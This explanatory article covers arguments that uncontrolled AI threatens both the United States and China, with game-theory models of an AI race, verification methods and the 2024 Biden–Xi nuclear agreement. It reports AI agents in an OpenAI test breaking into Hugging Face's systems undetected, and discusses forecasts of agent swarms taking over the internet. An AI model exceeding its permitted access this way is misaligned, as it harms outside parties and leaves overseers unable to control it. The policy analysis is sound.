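# Presenting dangerous AI as a threat to both the United States and China

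## What is the shared-threat message, and who uses it?

Companies in the United States and China lead the rest of the world by a wide margin in frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, and both governments treat AI as a matter of national power. The shared-threat message is that dangerous AI would harm both countries, so both gain by cooperating against it. Some scientists, campaigners and company executives make this argument, saying that an AI system beyond human control would be a disaster for both rivals. Analysts gave a short version in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, saying that by racing for supremacy, the two countries risk driving all of humanity "off a cliff".

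Washington is more used to the competition message, that the main danger is China reaching the most powerful AI first. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea through Wang and other technology executives, including the investor Marc Andreessen, who in an essay against safety regulation called Chinese domination the greatest single risk of AI. The reasoning is that the first country to build an AI that can improve itself will gain a permanent lead. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described this to the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 as the logic of a "winner-takes-all race", and said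 that almost no American policymakers then wanted formal talks with China on governing AI.

The shared-threat message combines two claims, that dangerous AI threatens both the United States and China and that both would therefore want to negotiate. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, roughly accepts the first but doubts the second. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, he granted that the Chinese Communist Party would dislike an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule. But he called it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would therefore want a negotiated solution, particularly while it believes it is behind.

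### Four dangers under one phrase

"Dangerous AI" can mean at least four things, and they do not all threaten both countries at once.

The clearest case of a common danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. A mild version has already happened. In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI did not know that its agents had got out until Hugging Face raised the alarm. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet. That forecast may be wrong, but such a swarm would be unlikely to stay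 within one country. The extreme version of loss of control, in which AI kills everyone, threatens both countries by definition.

The threat of misuse by terrorists or criminals is only partly shared. An engineered germ released in one country would probably reach the other. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, reports that Amodei told CBS News the two governments could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make weapons for bioterrorism. Cyberattacks are a weaker example of a shared threat. Both countries are exposed to the same sort of attacker, but an attack on American banks may leave Chinese ones untouched. Still, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to break into computer systems, in spring 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that alarm on both sides had prompted quiet discussions about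 an emergency channel.

A third possibility is an accident that sets off a military crisis. Suppose the agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese ministry instead. OpenAI would not have known, and Beijing would have had to guess whether it faced a malfunction or an American attack. A war that began with a wrong guess would hurt both countries. But the obvious remedies, a hotline and a rule that only people can decide to use the most dangerous weapons, do not require anyone to slow AI development.

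Another danger is that one state deliberately uses AI against the other. Amodei's example is a China that could dominate democracies with AI-driven drones. Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, is instead concerned about threats to China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes his warning that "certain nations and organizations" can now find software weaknesses at scale, with serious risks for China's critical infrastructure. Each government fears an attack by the other, and an attack that weakens one will usually strengthen its rival. They could still agree to limit such weapons, as rivals have limited others, but they would do so for mutual deterrence, which the shared-threat message proper does not cover. The competition message is based mostly on the danger of such attacks.

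### Who uses the message, and what they ask for

The campaign group ControlAI makes the most far-reaching request, which explicitly includes China. Connor Leahy, its executive director in the United States, told the Los Angeles Times that Washington should treat superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work) as a core threat to national security. He wants an international regime in which the United States and China monitor each other, so that neither builds machines that improve themselves. He argues that nobody can fully control the AI that exists now, and that it is getting stronger. His colleague Amadori adds in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that the development of powerful AI must be limited worldwide, because rules about its release to the public come too late. ControlAI has also advised Senator Bernie Sanders on a bill to ban superintelligence.

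In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a petition calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures and described the signers as a bipartisan coalition. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks. The petition names no country, but in Shanghai in July 2025 Hinton pointed to a case of rivals cooperating, when Washington and Moscow worked together to avoid nuclear war at the height of the Cold War.

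An essay on the Future of Life Institute's website discusses China in its reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had urged the United States to win the race. It argues that if the American sprint has some chance of killing all of humanity, it has the same chance of killing all Americans, so global limits may serve the United States better than winning. It adds, in a heading, that China "will likely understand its national interest". The whole argument depends on how large that chance is, which the essay concedes by also addressing readers who think it is small.

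Advocates hope this reasoning will appeal to both American parties because it lets a politician support talks with Beijing without trusting Beijing. A Republican can back a deal for national security reasons and still favor competing with China on everything else, while a Democrat who already favors regulation and diplomacy can back it without compromising.

Employees of the AI companies made a later and more limited request in *Pacing the Frontier*, a three-paragraph statement published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon had more than 1,200. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signers warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control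 the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for setting the pace of such work, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The statement does not mention China by name. The signers come closest when they say that each company, "and country", is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Some of them go further in individual comments, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Micah Carroll of OpenAI fears that in an international race to the bottom "no nation will win, and we will all lose together", which is nearly word for word the shared-threat message. The same post includes a suggestion that the United States and China would be enough to begin with, since other countries would follow them.

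The signers also did not say which danger they meant by "emerging risks". Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without endorsing any one view of how bad things might get. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, rightly objects that the phrase covers both today's agents breaking into other companies and the replacement of humanity. This matters for diplomacy because two governments could agree to address "emerging risks" while one had hackers in mind and the other extinction.

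It is unclear how much of the industry the letter represents. Andrew Trask, whose count Mowshowitz reproduces, compared 1,095 signatures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 4 percent of staff had signed, with Anthropic far ahead of the others. The signatories were unusually senior, however. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped to shape its wording. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest".

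### Both messages in one essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He argues for slowing down because AI now does a growing share of the work of building its successors, and because the Hugging Face break-in showed what a badly behaved swarm can do. His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, taking into account how hard it is to check compliance. This last step involves China, and KPBS quotes Amodei as writing that global pacing "will require cooperation with China".

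Amodei combines this shared-threat message with the competition message, which he uses to limit how much the United States may slow down by itself. Any slowdown, in a phrase that Shultz quotes, should be "limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. For example, if American companies were eight months ahead, they could spend up to eight months on safety without losing first place, but spending longer would require China to slow down too.

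In the same essay, Amodei asks for restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, because a bigger lead leaves more time for safety. For the same reason, he asks for action against unauthorized distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. He wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

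*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei gives two reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. The first is that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks of alignment (making AI do what its makers intend) that American companies "are carefully preventing". The second is that even if those projects avoided the risks, China could dominate democracies by military means. Bauschard sees a contradiction, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that the same AI will obey the Chinese state. That criticism seems fair for much talk of an AI race, but it largely doesn't apply to this passage, because Amodei considers both the possibility that the Chinese projects lose control, which is bad for everyone, and the possibility that they keep it, which is bad for their rivals.

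The words "carefully preventing" are harder to defend. Shultz calls the claim plainly untrue and complains that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China do not care about alignment. Amodei's own essay supports Shultz on the American half of the claim, because it says that less severe incidents like the one at Hugging Face have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The competition message also appears in other statements by Amodei and Anthropic. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted. In a policy paper on the state of the race in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI. Days after the September essay, Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, told a forum in Washington that "you cannot do safety from second place".

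The two messages can be consistent in principle and still undermine each other. China's state-run *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, speaking to KPBS, asked what cooperation would look like if Washington wants China's help with safety while denying it the most advanced computing power. In a reader's letter to *The Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that Beijing will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger", and would rather stress what both sides stand to lose. He accepts that the export controls themselves may be sound.

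Amodei and ControlAI disagree about AI more than about China. Amodei believes the danger depends on how carefully people build the technology. He says so at length in his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds. Anyone who agrees with him has a reason to care who is ahead, even if they fear loss of control most, because a careless leader is worse than a careful one. Leahy thinks no developer could control a superintelligence built on present methods, in which case it hardly matters whether an American or a Chinese company builds one first.

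## Why would two rivals cooperate against uncontrolled AI?

The shared-threat message appeals to self-interest, so neither government has to put humanity before the nation. According to the argument, loss of control would harm both countries, and racing makes it more likely because developers in a hurry spend less time on safety. If the harm is bad enough and likely enough, each country would prefer no race to a race it might win. Each should therefore hold back, as long as it expects the other to do the same.

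A small worked example uses numbers for how bad and how likely the threat is, and shows how they interact with trust, which the final proviso depends on.

### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative, not estimates. Two countries each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If one races alone and keeps control of what it builds, it gains G and its rival loses D. If it loses control, both lose L. The chance of losing control is p when one country races and q when both do. In a two-way race, each is equally likely to win.

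A country that races alone can expect a score of (1 − p)G − pL, where p is the chance of losing control of the AI, G is the gain from winning, and L is the loss if control is lost. Mutual restraint scores 0, so racing alone is better only if p is below G/(G + L). Suppose winning scores 10, losing to the rival scores −10, and losing control scores −100. The threshold is then 10/110, or about 9.1 percent. The table gives the expected scores for values of p above and below it.

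| | Low risk (p = 5%, q = 6%) | High risk (p = 20%, q = 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| One races alone: the racer | 4.5 | −12 |
| One races alone: its rival | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both race | −6 each | −25 each |

When the risk is low, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, a country gets 4.5 by racing and 0 by holding back. If the other races, it gets −6 by racing and −14.5 by holding back. So both race and get −6, though both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises to hold back are unreliable because each side gains by breaking them.

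At high risk, racing alone brings a payoff of −12, so a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. If it expects its rival to race, it should also race, because racing then brings −25 and holding back brings −28. This is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Either mutual restraint or a race that neither side wants can last in such a game.

With the high-risk figures, restraint doesn't require much trust. It is the better bet as long as a country sees more than a 20 percent chance that its rival is also holding back. Just above the threshold, restraint requires much more trust. With p at 10 percent and q at 12 percent, a country has to be more than 87.5 percent sure that its rival is holding back.

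The loser's loss, D, which the competition message emphasizes, does not affect the threshold, but it does affect how much trust cooperation requires. If D is 50 instead of 10, the high-risk case remains an assurance game, but the trust required rises from 20 percent to 62.5 percent. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be terrible can therefore fully accept the shared-threat message and still want much better evidence that China is complying. Distrust of China, which is common among American voters, makes cooperation harder still because it lowers their initial confidence that China will comply.

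People who use the shared-threat message are in effect trying to raise both governments' estimates of p. Persuading only one is not enough. If Washington accepts the high-risk figures but Beijing still believes the low ones, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington, expecting this, will race too. The same thing happens if both accept the high figures but each thinks the other does not. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organization RAND, likewise concludes that incentives will favor acceleration until both sides share "common knowledge" of the global risks.

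### How racing raises the danger

The example assumes that two racers are more dangerous than one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be. A less careful team is more likely to finish first, but its AI is also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The teams keep cutting precautions in response to one another until a further cut would add more danger than advantage.

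If two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster, and neither knows how capable either team is, the paper's formula gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. This assumes that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in skill would. The chance rises to 80 percent with five such teams, and falls to zero with two teams that consider each other's success only half as bad as a disaster.

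The last figure matters because people can change the level of enmity between rivals. An advocate who describes the other side's victory as a calamity, as Amodei does, may make the race more dangerous even while arguing to slow it down.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge can increase the danger. If each of the two teams learns how capable it is, the chance of disaster in the same example rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners on safety. The chance is also 67 percent if each team knows the other's capability as well, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts corners too. This complicates proposals to put inspectors inside AI projects, since an inspector who confirms compliance may also learn who is ahead. But no team in this model can decline to race, so the model helps show how dangerous a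 race becomes but offers little evidence about whether countries would agree to avoid one.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the premises of those who want the United States to race, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these premises.

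One danger of a race is war. A nuclear power that expects to lose its ability to retaliate may attack before its rival's AI is ready. Washington could avoid such an attack in only three cases. Beijing might not have noticed the stakes, but then there is no race to win. The project might stay secret, but one that large would be very hard to hide. Or Beijing might think it could win, but then the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

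If those who favor racing are right about how powerful AI could become, losing control of it is also more dangerous. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be an enormous threat to its own makers if it escaped their control. It would also have to improve very quickly to get that far ahead of everyone else, which would leave less time to develop ways of controlling it.

Finally, whoever controlled such a system could dominate their own country as well as others. An American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to defend. In the worked example, the danger of war raises p, and the danger to democracy reduces G. If G falls from 10 to 5, the threshold drops to 4.8 percent, and even the low-risk case becomes an assurance game.

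Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. They value mutual restraint at 10 for each state, racing alone at 2, a mutual race at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. (Their printed table matches their text only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is greater than one in nine.

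They acknowledge how this can go wrong. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. If Washington regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, it will build. So their argument shows only that rational states can avoid a race if each thinks the other is unlikely to race, which depends on how well each can assure the other. The argument also has little force for people who expect AI to shift military power gradually, since they have less reason to race or to fear a race.

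### Slowing down instead of stopping

Abraham and colleagues consider a milder choice, between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less weight to safety. In their model, the two countries compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. One of them always builds it, so they choose only how fast to go. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* had a similar choice in mind.

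The study's result follows the same pattern as the worked example. Suppose speeding up would raise a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent, and first place is worth 20 points more than second. Before counting any harm it causes, speeding up then has an expected gain of 0.3 × 20, or 6 points. If acceleration by either country harms each of them by less than 6 points, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, but if the harm is greater than that, mutual restraint is stable.

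The RAND researchers then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, so if one country speeds up, the other can punish it by doing the same from then on. This threat restrains both countries more easily when the slower pace brings good returns in the meantime and AGI is probably still many rounds away. It deters little when the next round might be the last. If that is right, governments will find it easier to agree on restraint early than just before a breakthrough. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once a model of the race includes risks that accumulate along the way, such as misuse.

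### Threats instead of trust

The threat of sabotage by a rival can also make racing unattractive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose this approach in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is the executive whose advertisement told Trump that America must win. They expect that if a state tries to dominate AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it is finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

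The leading state's rivals would have a reason to act whether it loses control of its AI, which endangers everyone, or keeps control, which gives it power over everyone else. They could start with spying and secret tampering with training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, missile strikes on data centers, and wider hostilities. In the low-risk column of the worked example, a lone racer expects a payoff of 4.5. If sabotage would replace that payoff with a loss of 10, a sabotage risk of about 31 percent is enough to wipe out the expected gain from racing. The threat of sabotage would therefore deter even a government that dismisses the risk of losing control, which the shared-threat message cannot do.

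Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work. They argue that militaries want the dangerous abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. But their own proposal also requires a lot of cooperation. They want the two sides to agree on what each rung of the escalation ladder means, and not to build fortified data centers. The precedent for leaving data centers unfortified is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They also want inspections, so that nobody bombs a data center that only runs chatbots.

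Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, regard deterrence as promising but doubt that it could do more than slow AI down. They also worry about escalation, because if companies learn to protect their projects against hackers and spies, only the threat of missiles remains. Hendrycks and colleagues count the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage because it helps hide sabotage, but it also means that a country whose training run fails for ordinary reasons may believe it is under attack.

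### Does the leader give up more?

Many Americans would object that their country is ahead, so it would give up more than China through mutual restraint. That is a good reason to refuse a deal only for someone who already thinks the risk is small. Suppose the leader would win nine out of ten two-way races. If the risk, q, is 6 percent, the leader can expect about 1.5 from an open race and 0 from restraint, so it does better by racing even if it trusts its rival completely. If q is 25 percent, the leader expects −19 from the race, and even a country that was certain to win would expect −17.5.

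Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, go further and argue that the country behind is the more tempted to race. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and they compare the cost of the catastrophe with the value of winning safely. Take a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty. When the two countries are level, their formulas give three possibilities:

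- If catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race.
- If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, they are in an assurance game.
- If it is worse than that, each holds back whatever the other does.

If one country has a 90 percent chance of winning when both play safe, it prefers to pause however mild the catastrophe, provided its rival pauses too. The country behind has a reason to gamble, so it will pause only if the catastrophe is at least 3.7 times as bad as winning is good.

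That reply depends on how a pause affects the leader's advantage. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two countries that pause keep the same odds of eventually winning, so the leader loses nothing by waiting. In the worked example, a pause means that nobody wins, so the leader gives up its head start. A real pause could resemble either case. If China used it to copy American models or build up its chip industry, the United States would lose much of its lead. Amodei calls for chip controls and action against distillation to prevent this. But a pause that preserves the American lead also keeps China in second place, and Beijing would have to be very worried about losing control of AI to accept that.

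### People disagree about the risk

Hunter Ash, a skeptic, thinks an agreement would make sense only for people who put the chance of doom "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, quotes his argument at length and replies to it. The post uses a simpler version of the worked example, in which the risk is the same with one racer or two, and arrives at the same threshold. Ash's figure is correct only if doom is no worse than winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk is enough to justify an agreement, and if it is 99 times as bad, a 1 percent risk is enough.

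The reply's arithmetic is sound, but people can still disagree about how bad doom is compared with the value of winning. Hendrycks and colleagues report that when Robert Oppenheimer asked the Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable in the first atomic test, Compton said three in a million. Applying that limit in the worked example means treating disaster as more than 300,000 times as bad as victory is good. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses the opposite attitude, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who share it would accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Leaders may also have private reasons to gamble. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that an aging decision-maker might see superintelligence as the only chance of escaping death.

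Expert surveys do not settle the probability either. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on several surveys. The median forecast for human extinction is often around 5 percent, but in data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on a similar scale. In the worked example, 5 percent produces a prisoner's dilemma and 15 percent produces an assurance game, so two officials could read the same survey and reasonably reach opposite conclusions. But if the harm from loss of control is set at 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 1 percent and both officials should want a deal.

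Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the danger seriously. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The paper's evidence, mostly from 2023 and 2024, includes open letters, American opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. The argument depends on both governments seeing the danger, but none of this evidence measures what Chinese leaders believe about loss of control.

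Each government may also think the risk lies mainly with the other, which makes cooperation harder. Suppose Washington puts the chance of losing control at 5 percent for an American project and 20 percent for a Chinese one. It still gains 4.5 by racing alone, and the more it fears Chinese carelessness, the more it wants to finish first. Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" these risks encourages this way of thinking. Advocates of cooperation have to persuade each government that its own engineers might lose control.

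### Could either side cheat?

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects any agreement to collapse because "breakout" is too easy. A country that fell a few months behind could stay behind forever, so each side would be tempted to break out of the agreement and would fear that the other was about to. Ash thinks compliance would be nearly impossible to enforce, and some American officials share that doubt.

Rivals might cooperate partly because, in an assurance game, neither wants to cheat if the other is complying. Katzke and Futerman infer that checks need not be perfect, because a state only has to be confident enough that the other side is complying. That is true, but the confidence required depends on how dangerous both sides think the race is. In the worked example, it was 20 percent in one case and 87.5 percent in another. If governments see the danger as real but not overwhelming, they will need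 very good checks. A government may also fail to control a company or military agency that cheats because it judges the risk differently from the president.

Inspectors would check whether a country has declared everything it should and whether its declarations are accurate, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material.

The first job looks feasible for large clusters of AI chips. Training the most advanced models has required enormous data centers, which are visible to satellites. Supply chains and energy use offer further clues. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest licensing every sale and transfer of advanced chips, and putting tamper-evident cameras in data centers to confirm that the chips are still there. A chip could also report its position by measuring how long signals take to reach it from known points. This would be accurate only to within tens or hundreds of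 kilometers, but that is usually enough to identify the country.

It is harder to tell what declared chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say inspectors could ignore clusters with too few chips, or the wrong type, for a large training run. The rest would need a check that detects forbidden training while letting the chips keep serving customers, since shutting them all down would be very costly. Chips that can run AI models but not train them would help, but Scher and Thiergart say some current chips of this kind are not limited enough. Cryptographers can prove that a computer carried out a certain calculation without revealing the data. But existing proofs do not hide the AI model's design, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), and companies guard those designs closely. Hendrycks and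 colleagues imagine AI inspectors that would examine a project on site and report only whether it complies, but they call the idea speculative.

Incident reports are only partly checkable. When an AI system harms an outsider, the outsider can confirm or contradict the developer's account, as Hugging Face could have done in July 2026. An incident that stays inside a company leaves traces only in that company's records. Whistleblowers and outside auditors might reveal some of these incidents, but even an honest company can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI, for example, had not noticed its agents' break-in.

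Some AI development is nearly impossible to check with present methods. Developers may learn to split a large training run across many clusters, each too small to attract inspectors' attention. Better algorithms may reduce the number of chips they need, and satellites can't detect those improvements. A country could also use AI systems to design their successors. This would mostly involve running existing models, so from outside it would look much like ordinary business.

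Faster AI development makes all of this worse. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that if automated research made progress ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take one year. If inspectors took three months to discover a violation, the violator would already have made two and a half years' worth of progress.

Cooperation also faces a political obstacle. Katzke and Futerman discuss work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it helps the other side's military. This tradeoff is mildest for weapons that look unlike civilian products and have no place in the civilian economy. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence meets both conditions, because it would need the largest data centers and nobody depends on it yet. Their argument is less convincing in 2026 than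 it was in 2024, because companies now use the same models to serve customers and to speed up their own research.

### Agreements that need little checking

Governments can avoid most of these problems by agreeing on less. An agreement needs few inspectors if cheating brings no advantage or is visible to everyone.

A hotline is the simplest case, because if one side never calls, the other is no worse off. The two countries could also promise not to publish the inner workings of models that could guide someone through making a virus. This promise would be easy to monitor because any publication would be public. Hendrycks and colleagues propose such a red line for models with the skills of an expert virologist. They also suggest placing large data centers far from cities, and satellites can confirm the locations.

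Keeping advanced chips away from terrorists is similar, because each country benefits from its own precautions whatever the other does. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Nunn–Lugar program, through which the United States helped to secure uranium and chemical weapons in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States didn't need to trust Russia's intentions to want Russian uranium secured. The comparison is imperfect because the chip tracking they recommend is also meant to catch smugglers who send American chips to China, which gives China a reason to resist it that Russia did not have with uranium.

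None of these agreements requires either country to slow down. They could reduce the danger from terrorists and from misunderstandings, but they would barely change the risk of losing control of AI in a race.

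## What did Biden and Xi agree about AI and nuclear weapons in 2024?

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said so before. The promise is easy to keep and needs few inspectors, since neither government gains much by breaking it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, still treats it as evidence that the two rivals can manage the dangers of AI together, so it is a useful test case for the message that dangerous AI threatens both countries.

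### From Woodside to Geneva

The United States had already pledged on its own in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for any use of nuclear weapons, and China's military had not done the same, according to Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI cited in Keaten (2024), *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*. Members of Congress have also taken up the idea in legislation. In June 2023 Sullivan suggested that the nuclear powers might agree to something broader, keeping "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment" of the weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*.

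Biden and Xi first took up AI at Woodside, south of San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on the subject, which says the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of "advanced AI systems" through talks between their governments. It does not mention nuclear weapons. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* found this unsurprising, because the two countries had barely discussed military AI and even a nonbinding statement was an ambitious goal. It added that Washington would have given up nothing by agreeing to one, because it had already made the commitment on its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the promise of talks a "modest deliverable" and noted that the Chinese account of it was vaguer than the American one.

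The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and Chinese officials from six bodies. It lists no defense ministry on either side. Before the meeting, an American official told reporters that the talks would cover the full range of risks, without saying whether nuclear weapons were a priority. The same official said restrictions on technology were "not up for negotiation" (CNBC Africa, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*).

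Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to American export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. The public summaries are politer but consistent with that account. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) says that the Chinese Foreign Ministry reported taking "a stern stance" on American restrictions, while the Americans reported raising concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese summary acknowledged that AI poses risks but didn't specify which ones.

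Several analysts blame the choice of delegates. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. That is probably only part of the explanation. Watson also lists China's science ministry, its industry and information technology ministry and its internet regulator, so Beijing had people who could have discussed AI models if it had wanted to. Even with different delegates, one side would still have come to discuss something the other had ruled out in advance.

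Sullivan has given two explanations for the Chinese attitude. One is that Chinese officials cared less than Americans about artificial general intelligence and more about putting AI to use in industry, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. The other is that they regard any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". Better evidence could change their minds if they only doubted the danger, but if they suspected a trap, American evidence might just make them more suspicious. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in powerful AI or as ignorant of its risks as they claimed.

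### How the nuclear sentence survived

A week after the Geneva talks, RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) proposed human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for later rounds. In June, Kurt Campbell, then deputy secretary of state, said China was reluctant to discuss anything that might imply a limit on its growing nuclear arsenal. But he thought it might discuss related subjects such as AI, The Washington Times (2024) reported, because both countries had some understanding of the problems AI could cause in nuclear command.

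Russia was another obstacle. Sullivan (2026) recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that Moscow had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so Beijing would be breaking with a friend by agreeing with Washington. At his briefing in Lima, a reporter pointed out that only weeks or months earlier, China had declined to sign a document from a conference in Seoul with a similar rule on nuclear launches. The reporter asked whether China had changed its position, and why. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing, but said that the two countries "did not have this agreement at Woodside" and "had this agreement today," according to the White House transcript.

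Sullivan has since said that negotiating the one sentence took "more than a year", in his essay, and "nearly a year", in an interview. The agreement, the only one of this period, seems to have come more from high-level diplomacy than from technical experts in Geneva persuading each other about AI. After Woodside, Biden's aides had said that Sullivan would keep talking to Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official, and Sullivan describes a series of meetings with his Chinese counterpart.

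### Two readouts and a correction

The two governments signed no document, so their agreement consists of what their separately published accounts of the meeting have in common.

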